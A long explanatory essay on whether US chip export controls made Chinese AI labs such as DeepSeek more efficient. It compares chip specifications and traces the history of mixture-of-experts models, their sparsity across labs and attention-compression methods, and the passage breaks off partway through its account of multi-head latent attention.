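# Did Compute Scarcity Make Chinese AI Labs More Efficient?

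## The claim, the chip restrictions and how cause could be shown

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which adds step-by-step reasoning to V3. Both performed nearly as well as leading American models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, far less than most people assumed such a model must cost. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that labs use to train such models.

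Many commentators linked these facts as cause and effect. According to this scarcity claim, the export controls left Chinese labs short of compute (the amount of calculation available to a lab, measured in operations or chip-hours), and the shortage led them to efficient methods that they would otherwise have developed later, less fully or not at all. The rival common-trend view is that labs everywhere were cutting costs in similar ways, and Chinese labs would have adopted these methods without any controls.

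### How the dispute began

Brookings' commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argues that "scarcity fosters innovation." In its account, a lab with plenty of compute has little need to use it sparingly, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not get a top model just by buying more compute, so they looked for cheaper ways to train one. The commentary does not compare Chinese methods with American ones, so its causal claim rests on the plausibility of this motive.

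Two days earlier Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had made a more specific argument about the H800, a chip that the American company Nvidia made for China to fit the 2022 rules. Thompson wrote that V3's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". With the H100, the unrestricted original, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped much of the optimisation. American labs had taken that easier route and paid Nvidia for better hardware. This form of the claim is more useful because it can be tested by looking up what the H800 lacks and checking whether V3's methods make up for it.

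Others saw ordinary progress. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei described V3 as an expected point on a falling cost curve and wrote that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. Amodei heads Anthropic, an American competitor, and wrote the essay to defend the controls, but readers can check his arithmetic. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model from late 2024 should cost a third or a quarter as much as an equally good one from nine to twelve months earlier. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models, which he counted as another factor of two. Together, these would make a cost about eight times lower normal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper.

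The result depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020, Amodei's own team published a figure of 1.68-fold a year for better algorithms alone. At that rate, V3 would be expected to be only about 3.4 times cheaper, and the actual drop in cost was larger. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a threefold rate estimated by the research group Epoch AI, which gives a factor of about six and puts V3 roughly on trend. The comparison also measures only the size of the gain, so a Chinese lab may still have kept up with the general trend because the controls pushed it to.

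CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found it strange to credit the controls with a pursuit of efficiency that was already under way. High-Flyer is a high-frequency trader, in a business where firms compete over billionths of a second. It was working hard to optimise its computers before any controls existed, though more for fast response than for cheap training. Every leading lab, American or Chinese, also had a large financial motive to save compute. But CSIS accepted that Chinese firms favoured ways of saving compute that suited the H800 because that was the most attractive research path open to them. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion, writing that the constraints "likely catalysed some of these innovations".

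### What a lab can run short of

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to predict the next token, and V3 has 671 billion of them. During training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for V3), and software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, one token at a time.

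Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that training takes a vast amount of arithmetic, while inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read the model and the conversation so far from its memory. Labs also spread training over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that if the interconnect bandwidth between these chips is low, they spend too much of their time waiting for data.

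A lab that is "short of compute" may be short of arithmetic throughput, memory, memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, and a method that relieves one shortage may do nothing for another. US chip restrictions have limited different resources at different times.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The rules of 7 October 2022 barred chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. CSIS, drawing on government and industry sources, reports that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China.

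Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It made the A800 by blowing some of these fuses on its existing A100, which slowed the chip's links to below the threshold without reducing its arithmetic speed. The H800, the equivalent version of the newer H100, took some minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not close the loophole until October 2023. For about a year, Chinese firms legally bought both chips in very large numbers.

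The October 2023 rules blocked the A800 and H800 by setting new limits on peak performance and performance density, which is roughly arithmetic speed per unit of silicon area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described as right at the new limits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reported that mass production was due in the second quarter of 2024.

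V3 appeared fourteen months after the second set of rules, so only the decisions made in 2022 and 2023 could have shaped it. Later decisions are relevant to later models.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia stopped shipping the H20 after Washington banned it, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The administration then announced that it would license sales, but it approved only small quantities. By December, Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In November, President Trump declined to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. In December he allowed sales of the H200, which has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. The Council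 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's.

The formal H200 rule followed on 13 January 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes its terms. The government now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Exporters must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under these terms, though Beijing has reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. A separate US rule of November 2026 covers computing that Chinese firms use overseas.

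### What the H800 lost and what it kept

The table compares the chips that matter most for the years before V3. Arithmetic speed is in trillions of operations a second (TFLOPS), for 16-bit numbers and for 8-bit numbers (FP8), which take less computing.

| Chip | Legal sale to China | 16-bit speed | FP8 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB version) | until October 2022 | 312 | none | 40 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
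| H100 (SXM version) | never | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 (SXM version) | until October 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | from 2024; by licence since 2025 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H100 row comes from Nvidia's datasheet, with the headline speeds halved because they rely on a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. The published H20 figures, listed in Viperatech's *Nvidia HGX H20 Enterprise 96GB*, don't rely on that shortcut. Lenovo Press gives link speed as the only difference between the A100 and the A800, so the A100's other values can come from Nvidia's A800 datasheet.

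The H800 has less than half the interconnect bandwidth of the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a drop from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second on NVLink, the connection between chips inside one server. The H800 also lost nearly all of its 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models. It kept the H100's speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

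The H800 also kept the H100's memory bandwidth, which early commentary got wrong. Thompson's piece in Stratechery attributes many of V3's innovations to the H800's lack of "memory bandwidth". The confusion may come partly from the chip having two forms, a plug-in PCIe card and a server module known as SXM. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* notes that the PCIe H800 has 2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth against 3.35 for the standard H100, which looks like a cut of about 40 percent. But Nvidia's datasheet lists the same 2 terabytes a second for the PCIe H100, so the gap comes from the chip's form and not from export rules. DeepSeek used the SXM version of the H800, which has the full 3.35.

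The slip matters because it changes which methods the controls appear to explain. The H800's design can explain methods that cut traffic between chips, and DeepSeek did a good deal of that engineering. Methods that save memory need another explanation, because the H800 was not short of memory bandwidth. If it had been, any method that reads less from memory would count as a response to the controls.

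### Worse chips and too few chips

A general shortage of chips could be that explanation, but a shortage is different from having to use degraded chips. During the year when H800 sales were legal, Chinese labs had worse chips but no obvious limit on how many they could buy. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the twelve months to the end of October 2023 (not all of it for AI), and there was almost no demand for smuggled H100s because the legal versions were good enough. Once the October 2023 rules took effect, the number of chips labs could get constrained them more than the quality of the chips.

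DeepSeek has reported both problems. Besides reporting the slow links, Zhao and colleagues describe a network design that could in theory join 16,384 chips, and write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the actual cluster to just over two thousand. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is first-hand testimony that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but it doesn't show whether they also led to inventions.

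It is also unclear how short of chips DeepSeek was. The two thousand H800s were one cluster. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 of these were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. Based on that estimate, Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's chip count was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American labs. The figures deserve some caution because SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. If they are even roughly right, Thompson's premise that DeepSeek was strictly confined to the H800 is false.

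The shortage of chips was more obvious at inference. When R1 became popular, DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of chips was a far more likely cause. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* likewise expected the controls to limit deployment and company growth, even if training a good model never required 100,000 chips. The gap in compute between the two countries has since become large. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

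Degraded chips and a shortage of chips should lead labs to make different kinds of savings. Slow links between chips give labs a reason to reduce the traffic between them. The H20 has full-speed links and more memory bandwidth than the H100 but only 15 percent of its arithmetic speed, so it gives labs a reason to reduce calculation instead. A shortage of chips encourages every kind of saving, and so does the wish to spend less money, which all labs share. This makes the claim that a shortage of chips made Chinese labs more efficient much harder to distinguish from the common-trend view.

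### How cause could be shown

The scarcity claim assumes a mechanism that economists call induced innovation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors try to find ways to use less of it. The usual example is that firms look for labour-saving machines where wages are high. Export controls limit the quantity or quality of chips and do not change their official price, but for a lab, a chip it cannot buy is much like one with a very high price.

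Moving 90 gigabytes at full speed takes 0.1 seconds over the H100's links and 0.225 seconds over the H800's. If the chips sit idle during the transfer, halving the traffic saves 0.05 seconds on the H100 and 0.1125 seconds on the H800. The same idea saves 2.25 times as much time for the lab with the slower links, so that lab has more reason to look for it and will put up with more trouble to make it work. But the idea also saves time on the H100. This is similar to a standard objection to Hicks, that a firm gains from saving any cost, including the cost of inputs that have not become more expensive.

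The example also shows why the strength of a claim matters. Someone who credits the controls with a method may mean that it would not exist without them, that it came sooner because of them, or that Chinese labs pushed it further. Thompson's phrase about decisions that "only make sense" on an H800 is close to the first claim. Saying that scarcity "catalysed" an innovation suggests the second. CSIS conceded only that Chinese firms prioritised some kinds of saving, which is a matter of degree. These claims need different evidence. A single unconstrained lab that arrived at a method independently refutes the claim that it would not otherwise exist. Showing that a method came sooner requires dates and an estimate of when it would have arrived anyway. Showing that a lab pushed it further requires measurements, such as how much of a model is active for each token.

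Nobody can rerun 2022 to 2024 without the chip restrictions. Four tests can substitute for that experiment, and all four should be applied to each technique.

1. Did the method come after the constraint? If a lab published it before October 2022, the controls cannot have brought it into being, though they may have led others to take it up or extend it. The dates differ by resource. Slow links were a problem from late 2022, while a legal supply limited to chips with weak arithmetic dates from October 2023.

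2. Does the method save the resource that was scarce? For a lab training on H800s, that means traffic between chips. A method that mainly saves memory bandwidth fails this test as a response to the H800, and may still pass it as a response to having too few chips.

3. Did unconstrained labs do the same? If they did, the controls were at least not necessary. The difficulty is secrecy, since American labs publish little about their best models. CSIS reports that American firms had already found some of DeepSeek's innovations and not disclosed them. A known match in America is therefore good evidence against the scarcity claim, while the lack of one is only weak evidence for it.

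4. Did more constrained labs do more of it? If scarcity drives the effort, the effort should rise with the scarcity. DeepSeek is an awkward case here, because by mid-2022 its parent company had more than 10,000 A100s and only four other companies in China had as many. Scarcity can also work in the opposite direction. Labs find efficient methods by running experiments, experiments take compute, and a lab with very few chips may discover nothing at all. So if the most constrained labs turn out not to be the most inventive, that counts against the scarcity claim less than it first appears to.

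## Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. This design, called a mixture of experts (MoE), saves more arithmetic than anything else in V3. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, reporting on a Stanford analysis, presents MoE as a direct response to US export controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* lists it among the innovations that let Chinese firms cut their computing costs, and describes China's approach as "partly driven by necessity".

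### How an MoE model works

A language model is a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary model, which researchers call dense, every token passes through the whole of every feed-forward network. An MoE model has many feed-forward networks side by side in most of its layers. These are the experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps for V3:

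1. The token reaches the layer as a vector, a list of about 7,000 numbers. A small component called the router compares it with a learned vector for each of 256 experts, which gives every expert a score.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The other 248 do no work for it.
3. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token whatever the scores.
4. The model adds up the eight outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores, and then adds the shared expert's output. The next layer has its own router and experts, so the choice starts again.

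In symbols, the layer turns a token's vector $u$ into

$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i(u)$$

where $T$ is the set of eight chosen experts, $E_i(u)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the weights $g_i$ come from the scores and sum to one. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and the experts come to specialise.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that, without correction, the router tends to settle on the same few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router picks them even more often, while the rest learn very little. If the experts are on different chips, a few chips also have long queues while others are idle. Engineers usually correct this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the training objective when the load is uneven. But a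 strong penalty pushes tokens towards less suitable experts.

### The arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that produce the prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, operations per token. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, so it needs 6 × 405 billion, or 2,430 billion, which is about eleven times as many. Training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama.

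The rule of six leaves out part of the attention computation. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the dense model, just under ten times as many.

A lab that cannot get more chips has a reason to prefer an MoE model, which can take much less time to train on the chips it has. The main stage of V3's training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same arithmetic speed, a dense 405-billion-parameter model would have taken about a year and a half on those chips.

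### A method older than the controls

The idea of dividing work among expert networks goes back to 1991. Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, made it practical for large language models in January 2017. They built models with up to 137 billion parameters. The best published model on their main benchmark then had 151 million in its core layers. Of their mixture-of-experts models, the one that used the least computation slightly beat that model with about 6 percent of the arithmetic.

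Google then applied the method to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a 600-billion-parameter translation model in four days on 2,048 of Google's own chips, sending each token to at most two experts. Training took 22 core-years of computing, while a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters had taken 235 core-years and translated less well.

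In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) routed each token to only one expert and reported training up to seven times faster with the same computing resources. They said MoE had not spread further because of "complexity, communication costs, and training instability".

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, December 2021) described a general-purpose language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion were active. On average, it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 across 29 tasks, and its training used 456 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3.

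Chinese researchers were also working on MoE. In March 2021 a team at Tsinghua University released *FastMoE* (2021), open-source software for training such models on ordinary graphics chips. The same month Alibaba described *M6* (2021), including a version with about 100 billion parameters that ran on 128 Nvidia A100s. By October the company had designed a ten-trillion-parameter successor, *M6-10T* (2021). This work took place at least a year before the first chip controls limited which chips Alibaba could buy. It rules out the strongest version of the scarcity claim, that Chinese labs would not have used MoE without the controls.

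The open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) that made MoE popular also came from outside China. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Each layer has eight experts, and each token uses two of them. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists Mixtral at 46.7 billion parameters, with 13 billion active. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that it outperformed Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks. Mistral was short of compute by American standards, but no export rule limited what it could buy. In March 2024, the American companies Databricks and xAI released DBRX and Grok-1, which *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists as MoE models.

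### What DeepSeek added

DeepSeek's first large models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, were dense, although the company had worked under export controls since its founding. It introduced its own version of MoE in January 2024. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argued that existing MoE models had too few experts. With only 8 or 16, each expert has to cover unrelated subjects, and several learn the same common knowledge.

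Dai and colleagues cut each expert into several smaller ones and had the router choose proportionally more of them, which kept the amount of arithmetic the same. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks eight of 64 and has more than 4.4 billion. They also set aside shared experts for common knowledge. When they switched off the shared expert in a trained model and let the router pick one more ordinary expert instead, prediction error rose from 1.808 to 2.414, a very large increase on this measure. They credited the prototype of the shared expert to Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022).

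Their comparisons are a better guide to what MoE saves than V3 against Llama, because the models within each comparison learned from the same data:

- With about 2 billion parameters, the new design matched a GShard-style model that had 1.5 times as many expert parameters and did 1.5 times as much expert computation.
- With 16 billion parameters, it roughly matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model using 40 percent of the arithmetic.
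- With 145 billion parameters, it roughly matched the dense 67-billion-parameter model using 28.5 percent. A variant with half as many active experts did so with 18.2 percent.

The last result was preliminary, since those models had been trained on only 245 billion tokens. The MoE models were also weaker on multiple-choice questions. The 16-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 48.2 for its dense counterpart. Dai and colleagues attributed this to its smaller attention layers. Still, the controlled savings of roughly 2.5 to 5.5 times are large, but well below the factor of ten or eleven from comparing V3 with Llama. The 16-billion-parameter model also needed more than twice as many total parameters as the dense model it matched.

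DeepSeek's other addition was a new way to balance the load, which it published in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) and then used in V3. Each expert gets a bias, a number that the software adds to its score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs get. Because the correction isn't part of the training objective, it doesn't pull the model's parameters away from predicting text.

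In one comparison, the new method spread the load far more evenly across experts without reducing quality. The busiest expert received 94 percent more tokens than average with the usual penalty and 3 percent more with the new method. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was almost the same at 9.604 and 9.599. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that V3 still uses a very weak balancing penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, although some descriptions wrongly say it has none.

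Both additions came after October 2022, so the export controls could have prompted them, but neither has an obvious link to the controls. Any lab benefits from more specialised experts and fuller use of its chips, and Dai and colleagues presented their work as a way to make experts more specialised. Alibaba had already dropped the auxiliary loss from M6-10T in 2021 because it took up memory and made little difference to quality.

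### Saving arithmetic at the expense of bandwidth

An MoE model has to keep all its experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than eight chips. A dense model with 37 billion parameters does about the same arithmetic per token as V3 and would fit on one.

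Since the experts are spread over many chips, each token's vector also has to travel to its experts and back. Zhao and colleagues count nine experts and a vector of about 7,000 numbers, with each number taking one byte on the way out and two on the way back, or nearly 190 kilobytes per token in each layer. Some of this traffic runs between servers over a separate network, and some runs within a server over the slower links that Nvidia gave the H800.

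DeepSeek's use of MoE fits poorly with the claim that scarcity drove efficiency. MoE saves arithmetic, which the H800 had in full, but uses more interconnect bandwidth, which was reduced on the H800. If slow links had been the main influence on DeepSeek's choice of architecture, the company should have been less likely to use MoE.

DeepSeek's kind of MoE makes the mismatch worse. Shazeer and colleagues warned in 2017 that network bandwidth could be a bottleneck. An expert must do enough arithmetic on each token to justify the time spent sending it, so they recommended larger experts, whereas Dai and colleagues made them smaller. Cutting every expert into four and choosing four times as many keeps the arithmetic constant but gives each token up to four times as many destinations. Dai and colleagues also tested the idea mostly on models for which the links between chips hardly mattered. The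 2-billion-parameter models fitted on a single chip, and in the 16-billion-parameter model all the experts of a given layer shared one.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a roughly 1:1 ratio of computation to communication at full scale, so without countermeasures the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek hid most of the communication time by exchanging data while calculating, and it limited how many servers each token could be sent to. V2, from May 2024, was already trained with penalties for uneven traffic between chips and uneven use of experts. Slow links may well have influenced how DeepSeek built its MoE models, but they do not explain why it chose MoE.

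A shortage of chips explains DeepSeek's choice of MoE better than slow links do. Even if DeepSeek had failed to overlap any of the communication between chips with computation, and V3's training had taken twice as long, it would still have finished in about a fifth of the time needed for a dense 405-billion-parameter model at the same arithmetic speed. A lab with too few chips should therefore choose MoE even when its links are slow. But the timing weakens this explanation. DeepSeek published its design in January 2024, so it probably did most of the work in 2023. H800 sales remained legal until October 2023, so for most of that year the controls restricted bandwidth more than the supply of chips.

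A dense model with 405 billion parameters doesn't fit on one chip either. Engineers often split the calculations within each layer across several chips, which also sends a lot of data over the links that Nvidia slowed. For that reason, Zhao and colleagues avoided this kind of splitting when training V3. Slow links are therefore most clearly a disadvantage for MoE when the alternative is a smaller dense model that needs little splitting.

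Fast links between chips also make MoE more attractive for serving users. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens a second for each user over the links DeepSeek had. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with much faster links, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but they suggest that American labs, which could buy such systems, stood to gain more from MoE than Chinese labs.

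The H20, by contrast, suits MoE very well because it combines weak arithmetic with full-speed links. It went into mass production only in 2024, after DeepSeek had published its design, but it could have given Chinese labs a reason to keep using MoE or to make their later models sparser.

### Are Chinese models sparser?

Almost every leading lab that discloses its designs now uses MoE. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* found that leading Chinese models had moved to it "almost unanimously" within a year. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses it, regardless of country. Adoption therefore no longer separates Chinese labs from Western ones, but the degree of sparsity might. One measure of sparsity is the share of a model's parameters that are active for each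 token, with a lower share meaning a sparser model.

The table gives this share for some prominent models. The figures from V3 onwards come from *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, a list that the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka maintains.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
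| GLaM | Google | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Grok-1 | xAI | March 2024 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
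| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 673 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
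| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |

The best evidence for the scarcity claim comes from 2024. Mixtral, DBRX and Grok-1 used about a quarter of their parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V2 used 9 percent and DeepSeek-V3 used 5.5 percent. Meta, which had far more compute, was still training its largest model as a dense one and released its first MoE models four months after V3. This fits the argument that labs with plenty of chips had less reason to make their models sparse. But the American company Snowflake released an even sparser open-weight model, Arctic, in April 2024, shortly before DeepSeek-V2. Arctic used 17 billion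 of its 480 billion parameters for each token, or about 3.5 percent. Google also had plenty of chips, and several years earlier it had built research models that were as sparse as DeepSeek-V2 or much sparser.

Any lead DeepSeek had in sparsity did not last. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both activate a smaller share of their parameters than DeepSeek's V3. Their share is about half that of Qwen3 235B and GLM-4.5, which came from Chinese labs under the same export controls as DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) contrasts Llama 4's few large experts with DeepSeek's many small ones. A model can therefore activate a small share of its parameters without using many small experts.

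The sparsest 2026 models on Raschka's list are Chinese, but by a small margin. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from September, has the lowest share of active parameters, at 2.9 percent. It uses 16 billion parameters per token when writing an answer and 8 billion when reading the user's prompt. Trinity Large is close behind the leading Chinese models at 3.3 percent. Its developer is a small American start-up, so saving money is enough to explain the model's sparsity.

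Among models with at least 200 billion parameters, the median share of active parameters is 4.9 percent for the 33 Chinese models on the list and 5.6 percent for the six from Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Cohere and Arcee. This small gap means little, because many of the Chinese entries are successive versions of one design and there are only six Western models. The Chinese models differ much more from one another, ranging from 2.9 to 9.4 percent. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has some of the least sparse models, as the scarcity claim would predict, but so does Cohere, a much smaller Canadian company.

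A lab can activate a small share of a model's parameters without using less compute. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, 2.8 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and needs correspondingly more arithmetic. Moonshot has used sparsity to build a much larger model.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest American models, because the labs keep their designs secret. It therefore sets China's best open models against American ones that are often a sideline for the labs that built them. It shows that labs without a chip shortage build models about as sparse as those of Chinese labs, but not whether their flagship models are as sparse.

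## Compressing attention

A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation in the feed-forward half of each layer but not in attention, which requires more computation as a text gets longer. DeepSeek has redesigned attention several times since 2024, and some observers credit the chip shortage. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group. Burke thinks Chinese labs found a more efficient method because they had less compute, "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as he says American labs initially did.

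### Why long texts slow a model down

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. For token $t$ this gives

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different learned matrices. Each parallel copy is a head, and V3 has 128 heads in every layer.

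A token's key and value do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache for reuse. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new one.

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out why this is slow. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, had also led the 2017 work on mixture-of-experts models. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can process every position at once and do a lot of arithmetic with each number it reads. In inference, each token depends on the one before, so the model has to produce them one by one. The ratio of memory access to arithmetic is then roughly

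$$\frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $d$ is the length of a token's vector and $b$ is the number of texts that the chip processes together. Chips calculate much faster than they read from memory, so this ratio has to be far below one. The term $1/b$ comes from reading the model's parameters. Serving more users at once shrinks it, because they all share the same parameters. The term $n/d$ comes from the KV cache, and more users do not help with that because each has a separate cache.

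### Storing less for each token

Shazeer's solution was multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own query but all heads share one key and one value. In a small translation model with eight heads, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while the translation score slipped from 26.7 to 26.5. Training time per token hardly changed, going from 13.2 microseconds to 13.0, so the saving was almost entirely in inference.

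Google used multi-query attention in PaLM, its 2022 large language model, but the method can reduce quality and make training unstable. In *GQA*, also from Google, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. They converted an existing model to this method using 5 percent of the model's original training compute. With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, and the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds but scored 46.6.

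DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), introduced with V2 in May 2024, compresses the keys and values instead of making heads share them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the steps for V3:

1. A learned matrix turns the token's vector of 7,168 numbers into a latent vector of 512 numbers, which goes into the cache.
2. Further learned matrices expand the latent vector into a key and a value for each head, with 128 numbers in each. The heads therefore still have different keys and values.
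3. The layer also computes a key of 64 numbers that encodes the token's position in the text. All heads share this key, and it goes into the cache too.

Expanding every stored token again at each step would take a great deal of arithmetic, but the software can avoid it. If $W$ is the matrix that expands a latent vector $c$ into a key, then

$$q \cdot (Wc) = (W^{\top} q) \cdot c$$

so the software can apply the matrix once to the current query and compare the result directly with the stored latent vectors. A similar step works for the values, as *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of inference speed, explains. Position has a separate key because the model encodes it by rotating the key through an angle that differs for each token. If the model rotated $Wc$ in this way, the rotation would come between $q$ and $W$, and the software would have to apply the matrix afresh for every stored token.

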